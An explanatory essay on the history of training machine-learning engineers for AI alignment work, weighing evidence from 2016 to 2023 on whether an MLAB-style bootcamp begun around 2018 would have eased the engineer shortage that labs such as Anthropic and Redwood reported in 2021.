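# Training machine-learning engineers for alignment work before 2022

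## The shortage of engineers and the programmes that began in 2021

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. People in the field worry that a very capable system with some other goal could do enormous harm, perhaps even ending human control over the future, and they look for technical ways to prevent it. Few people did this work in the early 2020s. In October 2021 Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment lab in Berkeley, California, guessed that about 100 people worked on alignment because of such risks, in roughly equal numbers at dedicated organisations, company labs and universities, plus a handful working independently. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives an estimate of around 300 people doing technical work to reduce existential risks from AI in 2022. Both figures are rough and they count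 slightly different things, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

In 2021 and 2022, several employers in this small field reported that they could not find enough engineers. The first sizeable training programmes opened at about the same time, too late to have prepared anyone for those vacancies. Whether hands-on training in machine learning (ML) begun around 2017 or 2018 would have produced the missing people depends a good deal on what exactly the employers were short of and what the new programmes taught.

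### Experiments on language models

Alignment work ranges from theoretical to empirical. Theorists reason about how future systems might behave, prove theorems, and look for properties a safe system should have. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing models.

A project under way at Redwood Research in 2021 is an example of empirical alignment work. The lab started with a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text, which wrote continuations of stories. Redwood wanted to modify it so that it would never continue a story by describing someone getting injured. It used adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that make the model misbehave and researchers feed those failures back into its training. Redwood's aim was to practise making a model avoid one kind of output very reliably, because it expected a similar problem to come up with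 much more powerful systems. It also wanted to know how well this simple method worked before anyone tried complicated ones. Every step requires ML engineering, because somebody has to write, run and debug the code.

Researchers were running alignment experiments before language models were useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used human judgements to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict the person's choices, and its predictions served as the agent's rewards. This was deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards for its actions, and it was the main setting for alignment experiments from about 2017 to 2019.

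In May 2020 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well at a surprisingly broad range of tasks. In a November 2021 essay, Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, an AI company with a declared focus on safety, wrote that AI safety had "suddenly developed an empirical subfield" as a result. Jones argued that GPT-3 itself might be harmless, but that it might already have some of the problems people expected in dangerous future systems, and that solutions found in it might carry over to those systems. Researchers who had only been able to predict what would go wrong could now run tests.

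"Suddenly" is a bit strong, given the work of 2017, but Jones was surely right about the amount of engineering. Experiments on a model of this kind depend on a stack of custom software, and he estimated that such projects run to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had put effort into learning to handle such projects before "the last 18 months", a period that began almost exactly when GPT-3 came out.

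Shah and Irving (2022), in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, described two groups with quite different needs at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab. The Scalable Alignment team worked mostly on large language models and valued experience with high-performance computing or with large codebases that many developers share. Many of the projects open to an engineer on the Alignment team used smaller models, which Shah and Irving called "less of an engineering challenge".

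### Engineers, scientists and leads

Employers hire research engineers mainly to build and run experiments, and research scientists mainly to choose and design them. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment effort in 2023, drew a similar line in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) when discussing which parts of alignment research a machine might take over. The first kind of work was implementing ML experiments, running them and looking at the results, and the second was working out which experiments would make progress on the problem. He thought speeding up the second kind would have a very large impact, because alignment is "still so vague and confusing" and experts disagree about the most promising directions.

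In practice the roles of scientist and engineer overlapped. DeepMind expected research scientists to have more research experience and a stronger record of papers, software engineers to be better at designing and building large shared software, and research engineers to fall in between. But capable research engineers could propose and lead projects there, and one had recently been last author on a paper, a position that in this field usually goes to the senior person. Anthropic drew no hard distinction. Jones thought the old picture, in which scientists devise prototypes and hand them to engineers to clean up, was putting good engineers off. They applied for research posts instead, and did badly because the lab assessed them on things they were worse at. At Anthropic the prototype itself now needed serious engineering.

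The distinction between research leads and contributors matters more for training than job titles do. 80,000 Hours describes leads as people who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, and contributors as those who carry out the research. The vast majority of leads have a PhD. Contributors to empirical work need above all to be very good at programming, and 80,000 Hours advises strong software engineers to apply for these posts right away, even with no ML background. A course of several weeks might plausibly turn a good programmer into a contributor, but it seems much less likely to turn anyone into a lead.

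### What employers lacked

Jones's essay is the clearest statement of a shortage of engineers. He called Anthropic "bottlenecked on aligned engineering talent" and added that he meant engineering specifically. More researchers and operations staff would be welcome, but the shortage of engineers limited the safety work. Several other safety organisations, which he didn't name, had told him they felt the same. An employee of Cohere, another company that trains language models, replied to the essay that this kind of technical talent was also a major bottleneck for its growing safety team.

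Jones advised anyone who could write a substantial pull request for a major ML library, such as PyTorch, to apply at once. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which the maintainers review before accepting it. A great many researchers build their models on PyTorch. Jones also asked readers whether they could reach that level "with a month or two of effort".

Jones wrote that every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before coming to AI safety. He required candidates to be great software engineers and easy to get on with, and everything else on his list was optional. An ML course could therefore only partly relieve the shortage he described, because a few weeks of teaching can show a fine programmer how to train a neural network but can't replace years of programming experience. Jones had meant to publish a companion piece on how to reach the standard,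 but he found the subject much harder than he expected and for the time being sent readers to a general guide to software engineering. One self-taught web programmer replied that trying to find a way into ML or AI safety had been frustrating for four years.

Redwood Research had given a more mixed account a month earlier, when it had ten staff. Asked about its biggest obstacles over the next five years, it first named the difficulty of hiring people who were good at some combination of leading ML research projects, executing them, and reasoning about how to attack alignment problems with applied research. It also feared a lack of compelling projects, since the theory was not well developed, and trouble holding the organisation together as it grew. These obstacles included a shortage of engineers to execute projects, but also shortages of research leads and worthwhile projects. Redwood also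 guessed that roughly 30 to 100 people outside the field would start working on alignment if the right institutions existed, which suggests that the problem was not simply a lack of willing people.

Statements from 2022 give mixed evidence of a shortage. In a May 2022 post, DeepMind sought both scientists and engineers and expected the competition to be stiff. An advertisement is weak evidence of a shortage, since organisations with plenty of good applicants also advertise. DeepMind also said that people often overestimated its requirements. Its rough test for a research engineer was whether the candidate could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours, and it did not require a PhD for that role. It required no ML experience for its software engineers.

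The Fund for Alignment Research, a nonprofit that four alignment researchers had recently set up, wrote in July 2022 that academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but often had no institution or hiring pipeline for finding them. Many talented people also wanted to contribute but had no stepping stone into the field. The fund began hiring research engineers on six- to twelve-month contracts and, in effect, lending them to researchers with projects. The problem looks at least as much like a failure to match people with projects as a lack of skill. Some employers also had no use for engineers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which did theoretical work with a research staff of two, wanted one or two more researchers in early 2022.

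By 2023 the reported shortage was largely of research leads. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023), a discussion memo by one of the people who ran MATS, argued that high-quality leads were the principal constraint and that it was "relatively easy to train/buy research contributors/engineers" by comparison. Kidd reasoned that anyone can copy an engineering course and run it at scale because ML tutors are abundant, whereas future leads need time with experienced alignment researchers, who are scarce. He added that Redwood had shrunk partly because it could not train or hire more research managers. Kidd's own programme existed to pair newcomers with experienced mentors, so he had a reason to favour this diagnosis, but 80,000 Hours also blames a shortage of managers for the difficulty of getting jobs in the field.

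The large labs kept hiring. Leike told Filan in July 2023 that OpenAI was recruiting many ML researchers and engineers, and was particularly interested in people who "haven't really worked that much on alignment before". This counts against the idea that the field needed its own training scheme, because a lab with OpenAI's money and name could recruit from the whole ML profession and teach alignment afterwards. OpenAI had not yet made much progress on this, however. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the same year, puts its scalable alignment team at about seven people in a company of some 400, and attributes this to the small supply of great researchers interested in the problem.

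By contrast, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a 2023 essay from inside Apollo, then a new safety organisation, describes the supply of talent as "so high" that strong candidates were failing to get into the training programmes, let alone into jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or Redwood. Both accounts can be true if employers were turning away capable juniors because they had nobody to supervise them.

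When yams, Carson Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed people across the field in early 2024, safety organisations with fewer than ten staff still said they needed ML engineers, but ranked them below "iterators", roughly, researchers who are good at pushing a line of experiments forward. MATS held more interviews in late 2025 and again found a lack of senior researchers able to supervise juniors, and 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck.

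The evidence for a shortage of engineers in particular is strongest for late 2021. It comes mainly from companies experimenting on large language models, and it consists of recruiters' testimony, with no count of unfilled posts. By 2023, people who looked at the field as a whole more often said it lacked leads.

### What the three programmes taught

The three programmes taught quite different skills, though people who discuss this history tend to name them together, as if they were early and late versions of one programme.

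AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) was a reading course. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The course grew out of a conversation in November 2020 between the researcher Richard Ngo and an organiser at EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often choose to focus on AI risk. The only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was then a discussion group, and keen newcomers tended to drop out because they lacked the background. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried it out from January to March 2021, in two groups of five, one led by Ngo and the other by Evan Hubinger, an alignment theorist.

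The public round followed that summer. The organiser had expected about 50 applications, but EA Cambridge received 268 or 258 (it gives both figures). It accepted 168 participants and had 28 facilitators. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and then met online in groups of about five for an hour and a half. Afterwards they could spend around ten hours on a project of their own. About 120 of the 168 attended at least three quarters of the discussions.

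The programme taught only a little ML, at the start. In summer 2021 Ngo gave an introductory talk for people with little background. The version planned for early 2022 had an optional opening week with an hour and forty minutes of core reading and videos, or two hours for someone who also needed the basics of statistics. The rest of the syllabus covered arguments that AI is dangerous and proposals for making it safe, including the human-feedback experiments of 2017, which participants read about but did not have to reproduce. EA Cambridge, which organised the programme, listed training people in ML as work still to be done and gave the ML for Alignment Bootcamp as an example.

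MLAB, the engineering course, was a bootcamp to teach modern ML engineering to people interested in alignment. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports the alignment community, announced it in autumn 2021. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. The course ran in Berkeley from 3 to 22 January 2022, with engineers from alignment organisations as teachers and all expenses paid.

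The organisers planned for about 20 people. Redwood Research told unsuccessful applicants in a message that it had made room for 30 but could still take only a small fraction of the 500 who applied, and that many of those it turned down seemed very promising. One of these applicants shared the message in an online discussion. Redwood later publicly confirmed only that it had "many more applicants than spots" and that 28 people took part. If the figure of 500 is right, about one applicant in eighteen got a place.

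The core of MLAB was pair programming, in which two people work on the same code together. Redwood Research described about eight hours of this a day, five or six days a week, plus lectures and reading. Over three weeks, that comes to 120 to 144 hours of coding, compared with roughly 25 hours of reading and discussion in AGISF. Participants built many small things in a fixed order. Shlegeris thought people learned much faster this way than by reading papers or trying to replicate a whole one, because they found out sooner whether their code worked.

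Applicants to Redwood's course had to be strong programmers already and comfortable with about a year of university-level applied mathematics. Redwood expected them to know what an eigenvector is and to be able to pick up Jacobian matrices (tables of the partial derivatives of a function with several outputs) fairly quickly. It scheduled a second run for August 2022 with about 40 places, and planned more material on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network.

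MATS began as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program. In December 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group, announced that it had been running a six-week trial with Hubinger as the only mentor. The organisers had asked AGISF facilitators for promising participants, interviewed them, and selected scholars, whom they paid to work ten hours a week. The scholars went through Hubinger's reading list, and each rewrote and extended an existing piece of alignment research. Hubinger then judged the results to decide who would go on to two months of original work on problems from his own list. When a reader wondered about the focus on theory, the organisers explained that they meant reasoning about alignment "from first principles" rather than running experiments.

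Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended three grants totalling $195,000 for the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS). The programme grew quickly. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* lists six mentors for that summer, and its *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* lists seventeen. MATS later became a much broader research programme, but at first it took people from a reading course and trained them as theorists, so it would not have helped Anthropic find PyTorch developers.

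Of the three programmes, only MLAB taught engineering, and it first ran about twenty months after GPT-3 came out. Smaller hands-on training schemes had existed since at least 2018.

### The counterfactual, stated exactly

Whether earlier training would have eased the shortage of engineers depends on the kind of training. The relevant case is a hands-on, intensive course like MLAB, for people who could already program, starting in 2017 or 2018 and running repeatedly. Its first cohorts would have learned largely on deep reinforcement learning, since most of the experiments then used it. A version of AGISF begun in 2018 might have persuaded more people that alignment mattered, and a version of MATS might have produced more theorists, but neither would have met the need that Jones described.

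The outcome to measure is the number of additional researchers doing empirical alignment work in 2022 and 2023, whether they are called engineers or scientists. An additional researcher is someone doing alignment work who would not have been doing it by the same date without the programme. This excludes graduates who would have arrived anyway through a doctorate or a job at a technology company, and those who go on to make AI systems more powerful. Because employers in 2023 were mostly looking for leads, it also matters how many of the additional researchers could have run a project by then, with four or five years of experience.

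The comparison is with actual history, in which MLAB opened in January 2022, the smaller schemes continued, some people taught themselves, and the large labs hired engineers from the wider industry.

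## The main views on whether earlier training would have helped

Hardly anyone has argued directly about whether an engineering course in 2018 would have helped. From 2021 onwards, people in the field argued about how fast it should grow and why newcomers found it hard to enter, and the four views below on earlier training are constructed from those arguments. Each view's premises are stated separately because some of these people would accept a premise of one view but reject its conclusion.

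### Earlier training would have paid

1. A good programmer can learn enough machine learning to be useful in weeks or months, so a course is short and cheap.
2. More people wanted to do alignment work than could find a way into it.
3. Enough graduates of a course would have found alignment work and stayed in it.
4. Experience compounds. Someone who started in 2018 could have led projects and taught others by 2022.

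If all this is right, a course started in 2017 or 2018 would have given the field noticeably more engineers, and a few more leads, by the time employers ran short of them.

Ryan Kidd of MATS comes closest to asserting that earlier training would have helped. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he wrote that training programmes "arrived late relative to need", citing MATS, BlueDot Impact and ARENA, an engineering course, among his examples. He acknowledged a conflict of interest and warned that the essay was less well substantiated than he would like. Buck Shlegeris, who designed MLAB's curriculum, has also come to view early starts favourably, saying in 2026 that any rule of thumb against working on MATS early "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity". But MATS trains researchers under mentors, so its success doesn't show that an engineering course would have done as well.

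80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did in 2025, and it attributes much of the growth to deliberate recruiting and training. If that's correct, starting earlier should have produced a larger field sooner. But the rise of language models also drew people in during those years, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

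The claim that training is short comes from people who moved into ML themselves or hired others who had. Jones, in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, wrote that someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability needed a few months of full-time work before ML was no longer the obstacle to getting hired. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview with two engineers who had left doctorates for jobs at AI labs. Daniel Ziegler had prepared for six weeks. Catherine Olsson guessed that most software developers could make a similar move, although she stressed the role of luck and the free time that retraining takes.

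Evidence of unmet demand for training comes mostly from later years. MLAB received about 500 applications in late 2021, well after GPT-3. *RAISE post-mortem* (2019) contains an earlier sign. Its author, who founded a project that spent about two years building an online AI safety course before it closed, recalled many smart people who wanted to do the research and seemed to lack mainly a good education.

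An early start looks attractive because its benefits compound. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the simplest version of this argument. If, instead of doing a little direct work, you use that time to get an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of their career, you nearly double your lifetime impact. The essay notes that this depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can win over people of similar talent. A course makes the same trade on a larger scale, exchanging a few weeks of its teachers' time for years of its graduates' work.

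The trade is worthwhile only if the graduates go on to do alignment work, and the programme's supporters tend to discuss that assumption least.

### There were too few places for trained people

1. A trained engineer can contribute only in a suitable place, meaning a job or funded position with the supervision, models and computing power the work needs.
2. In 2018 there were few such jobs and few people able to supervise newcomers. Before GPT-3 there were also few models on which an experiment would reveal much about dangerous future systems.
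3. Training people doesn't create places, or does so only slowly.

On this view, a course would have changed little, because most of the extra graduates would have waited, left the field, or taken a job that somebody else would otherwise have filled.

Some of the best testimony comes from *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, which Chris Leong published around the end of 2021. Evan Hubinger told Leong that none of the existing places could grow quickly, and suggested a new organisation to house people. Adam Shimi coordinated mentors for AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in teams. He described a chicken-and-egg problem in which AI safety research had plenty of money but not enough spots, and new organisations were hard to set up without experienced people. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, which advised people trying to enter the field, thought someone should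 ask the major organisations why they weren't twice as big, and suspected that money wasn't the reason.

All three were describing 2021. The field was smaller in 2018, so places were presumably scarcer, but fewer people were looking for them too, and the argument depends on the ratio of places to people looking. Hubinger still saw some value in training, and he wanted other researchers to copy the mentoring he was doing for MATS.

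A lack of supervisors would limit how many engineers even a well-funded organisation could use. Shlegeris told Leong that for every researcher he expected to hire two research engineers and one infrastructure engineer. At that ratio, a lab with five researchers could use about fifteen engineers, and training more would do little good until it found another researcher. Another of Leong's interviewees, who was anonymous, said that few people could both do alignment research and manage it, and that these skills take time to develop. Yet the same person said that many people had projects they wanted to run and just needed ML engineers, so the few existing supervisors may still have needed more engineers.

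Some experiments were worth an engineer's time before 2020, so the point about models supports only the weaker claim that there were fewer of them, at fewer organisations. In 2018 Ziegler was working on OpenAI's safety team, which had already begun to apply learning from human feedback to natural language as well as simulated robots. He told Wiblin and Harris that the team could "absolutely use just more engineering effort", and that his work freed researchers such as Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving to think about the overall design of their methods.

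The premise that training doesn't create places can also be disputed. In May 2023, MATS replied to critics who said there weren't enough jobs for its alumni by pointing out that three alumni had started teams or organisations that took on other people, including Apollo Research. If some trainees found organisations, an early cohort creates places for later ones. The case for early training depends on something like this being true. It's less clear that bootcamp trainees would have founded organisations, because a bootcamp leaves little time to develop research ideas.

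### Engineers could be trained or hired when the need arose

1. In 2021 employers wanted strong software engineers above all, and treated ML experience as a bonus.
2. The software industry already produced such people, in far greater numbers than any alignment course could.
3. They could pick up the ML they lacked within months, on a short course or in the job.

Employers and funders therefore lost little by waiting. They could find engineers once they knew what work they needed done, and a course three years earlier would have trained people for work that nobody could yet describe.

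This argument combines claims by several people, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of them. Jones stated the first premise while complaining of a shortage, and he also offered some support for the rest. Of the 24 Anthropic technical staff he surveyed, twelve had doctorates, nine of them in physics, two in philosophy, one in biology and none in ML. (Anthropic had since hired two people with ML doctorates.) When Google Brain hired Olsson, she didn't know enough TensorFlow, Google's ML software, to do the job, and she learned it there.

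The obvious objection to the view that industry could supply engineers on demand is that it evidently didn't, at least at first, since Anthropic couldn't find enough of them in late 2021. Jones blamed a lack of awareness, a very high bar, and a mismatch of skills. He wrote that the missing skills were experience with numerical and distributed systems (the latter being software that runs across many machines at once), and "not particularly ML". The shortage therefore doesn't clearly support earlier training either, because an ML course wouldn't have addressed Jones's complaints very directly, except by making more engineers aware that the jobs existed.

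Waiting also slows a lab's experiments, even if the lab can fill every vacancy within a year or two of noticing it. Early training might have prevented some of that delay. MLAB provided the quick retraining that this argument relies on, but only once Redwood and others already wanted the engineers.

The argument is weakest for research leads. A lab can hire someone with ten years in industry, but until recently it could not hire anyone who had spent many years running alignment experiments, because hardly anyone had run them. If the field's shortage in 2023 was of people who could direct projects, it matters a good deal whether industry experience can substitute for time spent in alignment research.

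### Extra engineers might have done harm

1. The skills that an alignment engineer needs are also the skills needed to make AI systems more powerful.
2. Capabilities work offers more jobs, and often better pay.
3. A course would therefore send some of its graduates into capabilities work, including people who would otherwise have stayed out of it.
4. The harm they did by speeding up AI development would outweigh the good done by the graduates who worked on alignment.

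A commenter on Kidd's essay came close to this conclusion for the field in general, and criticized efforts to scale it up for "shoveling talent into" the leading AI companies. The commenter also argued that safety researchers at these companies have pressured large numbers of people to understate how difficult and risky the problem is, so that even a graduate with a safety job can do damage. Kidd replied that, other things being equal, he would like more people doing safety work at Anthropic. He agreed that AI companies doubling or tripling in size every year was bad for the world, but thought it was also bad if the supply of safety researchers failed to keep up.

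Janus, a researcher at the open-source group EleutherAI, told Leong of a related fear that outreach to conventional AI researchers would attract the attention of many more capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher the field gained. But Janus added that so many people already worked on capabilities that a few more might make little difference. Janus worried more that a giant technology company or a government would "wake up" and pour resources into the race. A course for a few dozen programmers seems very unlikely to have caused that.

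MATS answered the harm argument with a rough exchange rate. It guessed that one more median MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, since much capabilities work is unimportant and safety has more easy problems left to solve. One can turn this into a break-even point. If one alignment researcher offsets *k* capabilities researchers, a programme does more good than harm as long as the share of its graduates who enter alignment is greater than

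1 / (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 5, the share of graduates who go into alignment must exceed about 17 per cent, and with *k* = 10, about 9 per cent. These figures assume that none of the graduates would otherwise have done either kind of work, and they depend on a guess about *k*. A gifted engineer who joined a leading lab in 2018 might have sped up capabilities work far more than the median capabilities researcher, in which case *k* would be much lower. If *k* were 1, half the graduates would have to go into alignment for the programme to break even.

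MATS also argued that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in ML, computer science, maths or physics, so training them could add little to AI capabilities. That argument is weaker for a bootcamp for software engineers, many of whom might never have worked with ML otherwise. Such a bootcamp could more easily copy MATS's other safeguards, which were to pay much less than an industry internship and to require scholars to know roughly what AGISF teaches. MATS noted that MLAB did not require this knowledge.

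Training programmes can also do harm even if none of their trainees go into capabilities work. In 2019, an insider told the founder of RAISE that the field needed to grow in quality more than in quantity, because it already had plenty of low-quality research. This worry applies more strongly to people who choose research questions than to engineers who build experiments under someone else's direction.

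### Adding people and bringing them in sooner

A programme can bring in someone who would never otherwise have done alignment work, or someone who would have entered the field anyway. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one researcher said there was a good chance they would never have entered the field without the camp. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, said he would probably have gone into governance work regardless, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner.

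The effect of earlier training on the 2022 headcount depends a good deal on when people would have entered the field without it. Suppose three programmers take a course in 2018 and start alignment work the next year. Without the course, the first would never have entered the field, the second would have entered in 2024, and the third in 2021. The course adds the first programmer to the field permanently. It adds the second to the headcount in 2022 and 2023, but not from 2024 on. The third would have been counted in 2022 anyway, but the course gives that programmer about three years' experience by then instead of one.

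Early training could have been worthwhile even if it added hardly anybody to the field. Suppose that a course brings eight people in eighteen months early, with all of that extra time falling before 2022. They supply twelve extra years of work, as many as three new people would supply between the start of 2018 and the start of 2022. A headcount in 2022 would be higher only in the case of the three new people, because the other eight would have joined by then anyway. The benefit of bringing those eight in early would be finished experiments and perhaps people ready to lead. MATS used this reasoning when it suggested that much of its benefit came from accelerating researchers, and that the immediate hiring of alumni didn't capture it.

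Training engineers earlier is worth less if they spend the extra time waiting for a job, or if the early years teach them things that a strong industry engineer could pick up in a month in 2021.

The benefit of training someone also depends on whom the employer would have hired instead. Ziegler thought that if OpenAI hadn't hired him, the safety team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least the next half-year or so. So even someone entirely new to the field may add only about half a year of work at a given employer, because the employer would eventually have hired another person. The gain lasts longer if that other person then takes an alignment job that would otherwise have stayed empty. If there are no empty jobs, the gain is only the difference in quality between the two candidates.

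### How the views fit together

The strongest case against a 2018 course combines two arguments, that there were too few jobs and that industry could supply engineers. Before 2020 there would have been few jobs for the course's graduates. Afterwards there were more, but employers could fill them from the wider industry, with a short conversion course where necessary. On this view, the shortage of late 2021 was a lag while recruitment caught up with a new kind of research.

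The arguments for early training and for waiting both rest on the premise that a strong programmer can learn ML quickly. If so, a course takes little effort to start early, but little is lost by postponing it. An advocate of starting early therefore has to argue that something else is slow, such as learning to judge which experiments are worth running, or finding people who care about the problem. Kidd thought engineers were easy to find compared with leads, but he could consistently complain that training programmes came late if he mainly meant programmes that produce leads.

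The argument that earlier training would have done harm is stronger if alignment jobs were scarce, because graduates who couldn't find one would have had more reason to take a capabilities job. It is weaker if AI companies could already hire as many good engineers from industry as they wanted, because a few dozen more would hardly have sped them up. Someone can also believe that earlier training would have produced more alignment researchers but would still have been a mistake, if they think the graduates who went elsewhere would have done more harm than the extra researchers did good.

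### Three questions of fact

Whether earlier training would have helped depends partly on how long it takes a good programmer to become a useful machine-learning engineer, and how long the skills stay useful. Early graduates would have been ready for the jobs of 2021 if much of what they learned about deep reinforcement learning carried over to large language models. If little of it did, they would have needed retraining, and waiting would have done less harm. It also matters whether the slow part of becoming a lead starts with a course or only with a real project.

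Whether earlier training would have helped depends partly on how many jobs there were between 2018 and 2021, and whether trained people could have created more. This number includes jobs that employers would have opened for a good enough candidate, as well as those they advertised. It also depends on how many researchers had time to direct an engineer's work. If there were only a handful of jobs, early training could have added little before 2021, however good the teaching.

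The last question is how many trainees would have entered alignment only because of the training, and how many of those would have stayed. A high share of graduates in alignment jobs is encouraging, but it proves little if most of them would have taken such jobs anyway. Likewise, graduates working in capabilities count against a course mainly to the extent that the course led them there. Even for recent programmes, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that there is little information about what proportion of people who complete technical research fellowships go on to build careers in the field.

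## Hands-on training offered between 2016 and 2020

Nobody ran a course like MLAB in 2018, but several organisations were already paying, teaching or mentoring people who wanted to learn machine learning for AI safety. Their records are the closest thing to a trial of such a course in 2018. Most of the schemes were tiny and few tracked their trainees for long, so they are better evidence of what someone could have taught then than of how well a larger course would have worked.

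The programs also served different purposes. In some, participants wrote and debugged ML code, while in others they discussed arguments about AI risk and met possible employers. OpenAI's programs were hands-on and well funded, but they mostly prepared people for AI research in general.

There was almost no hands-on training in 2016. That September the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, tried out a version of its workshop for people in ML, with most of the usual content plus a day of discussion about alignment. Hands-on programs began in 2017 and 2018.

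### MIRI's retraining grants

The closest precedent was the AI Safety Retraining Program of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit best known for mathematical work on alignment. In June 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant for the program. MIRI planned to offer three to six months of stipends, structure and guidance to programmers and other technically able people considering a move into work on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI thought the stipends would make it easier for people to leave their jobs and focus on safety full time.

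In September 2018 MIRI reported that it had made two grants so far. It took no formal applications, but anyone interested could email Buck Shlegeris, who was choosing the candidates. He had recently joined MIRI from the software industry and later designed MLAB's curriculum.

The only public results seem to be those Buck Shlegeris gave when someone asked about the programme online. By then, MIRI had made three grants, all to people he had come across while recruiting for it. One recipient had not yet finished. The other two had both replicated several deep RL papers, which means rebuilding the published experiments from scratch. One of them got a job working on AI safety, and the other took a data science job and hoped to work on AI safety at some point.

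Shlegeris probably replied in late 2018 at the earliest, and perhaps much later, because the person who asked had read MIRI's September 2018 update and the grants lasted for months. He didn't think any other public information about the programme existed. No later results appear to have been published, and it is unclear how the third person fared or whether the data scientist ever moved into safety.

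Two completed grants, which led to one safety job, are too few to estimate the underlying success rate with any confidence. Shlegeris also mainly wanted people who were already fairly sure about working on AI safety. MIRI was already trying to recruit such people, and they might well have found their own way into the field. He would also have considered someone who was excited about ML but sceptical of AI safety, if they wanted to spend a few months engaging with the arguments.

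By mid-2018 a large funder had made grants for programmers to retrain in ML so they could work on safety, more than three years before Jones complained that Anthropic couldn't find enough engineers. MIRI hasn't published what it spent. If the whole sum went to these three people, it came to $50,000 each.

The grantees may also have learned more slowly than a class would have, because they replicated whole papers instead of doing the small exercises that Shlegeris later preferred for MLAB. A bootcamp in 2018 could have used such exercises, so MIRI's results may understate what one could have achieved.

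### Advice for people teaching themselves

People without a grant could still follow written advice. The most detailed was *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, a guide by Catherine Olsson of Google Brain that 80,000 Hours published in November 2018 alongside the interview with her and Daniel Ziegler.

Some engineering jobs on safety teams required no ML, and Olsson thought a software engineer who could pass a Google interview might be ready for them. The other jobs required a few months of learning to implement and debug ML algorithms.

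Olsson recommended starting with an online course and then picking a subfield that mattered to a particular lab. Her suggestions were deep RL, interpretability, proofs that a neural network behaves reliably, and defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. The learner would read a few dozen of the subfield's key papers and reimplement a few of their algorithms. Olsson thought this stage would take at least 200 hours, or five weeks full time. That's somewhat more than the 120 to 144 hours of coding in MLAB, and the learner would have no teacher.

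At this stage people needed something to show an interviewer, but they didn't have to read widely, invent a new algorithm or even study safety. Olsson also advised people to write to the team they hoped to join and describe their plans, because the team's manager might keep them from studying the wrong things. Ziegler had done this before his six weeks of deep RL, and Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, advised him.

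The guide also listed vacancies. OpenAI's safety team, MIRI and Ought (a nonprofit trying to put alignment ideas into practice) had openings for engineers with no ML experience. DeepMind, Google AI, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley) had openings for people who could already implement ML. Readers who couldn't get a safety job could look for other work that would give them relevant experience, or apply for a one-year residency at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber or Microsoft. Companies were already running ML training, so a safety course would have had to offer something extra.

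Olsson's guide described in some detail the work engineers should train for and named teams that were hiring, which counts against the claim that nobody could yet describe this work three years before the shortage. But her main example, Ziegler's preparation, suited OpenAI's focus on reinforcement learning at the time and might have been less useful for work on language models. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that they didn't need to know as much about AI safety as the guide had implied.

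It's unclear how many people followed this advice. Some of them would have trained themselves anyway, and an early bootcamp might have drawn on the same people.

### OpenAI's course and workshop

In the same month, OpenAI released *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free set of teaching materials. In the introduction, OpenAI said that people often asked how to get started in AI safety. It advised them to study deep learning, and deep RL in particular, because it expected both to be central to powerful AI. It added that making such AI safe required skills that were "currently in short supply". This is a single remark with no figures behind it, but it suggests that at least one lab saw a shortage of deep RL skills in 2018.

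Learners found deep RL hard to pick up from papers, which often left out details needed to make an algorithm work. Much of the existing software was also hard to learn from because it wrapped the algorithms in a larger framework. OpenAI therefore wrote short, separate programs that closely followed each algorithm's mathematical outline. The launch version covered six algorithms, and OpenAI also supplied an introduction to the theory, a reading list, a few exercises and an essay on growing into a research role. The original code used TensorFlow. OpenAI added a PyTorch version in January 2020 and planned no major updates after that.

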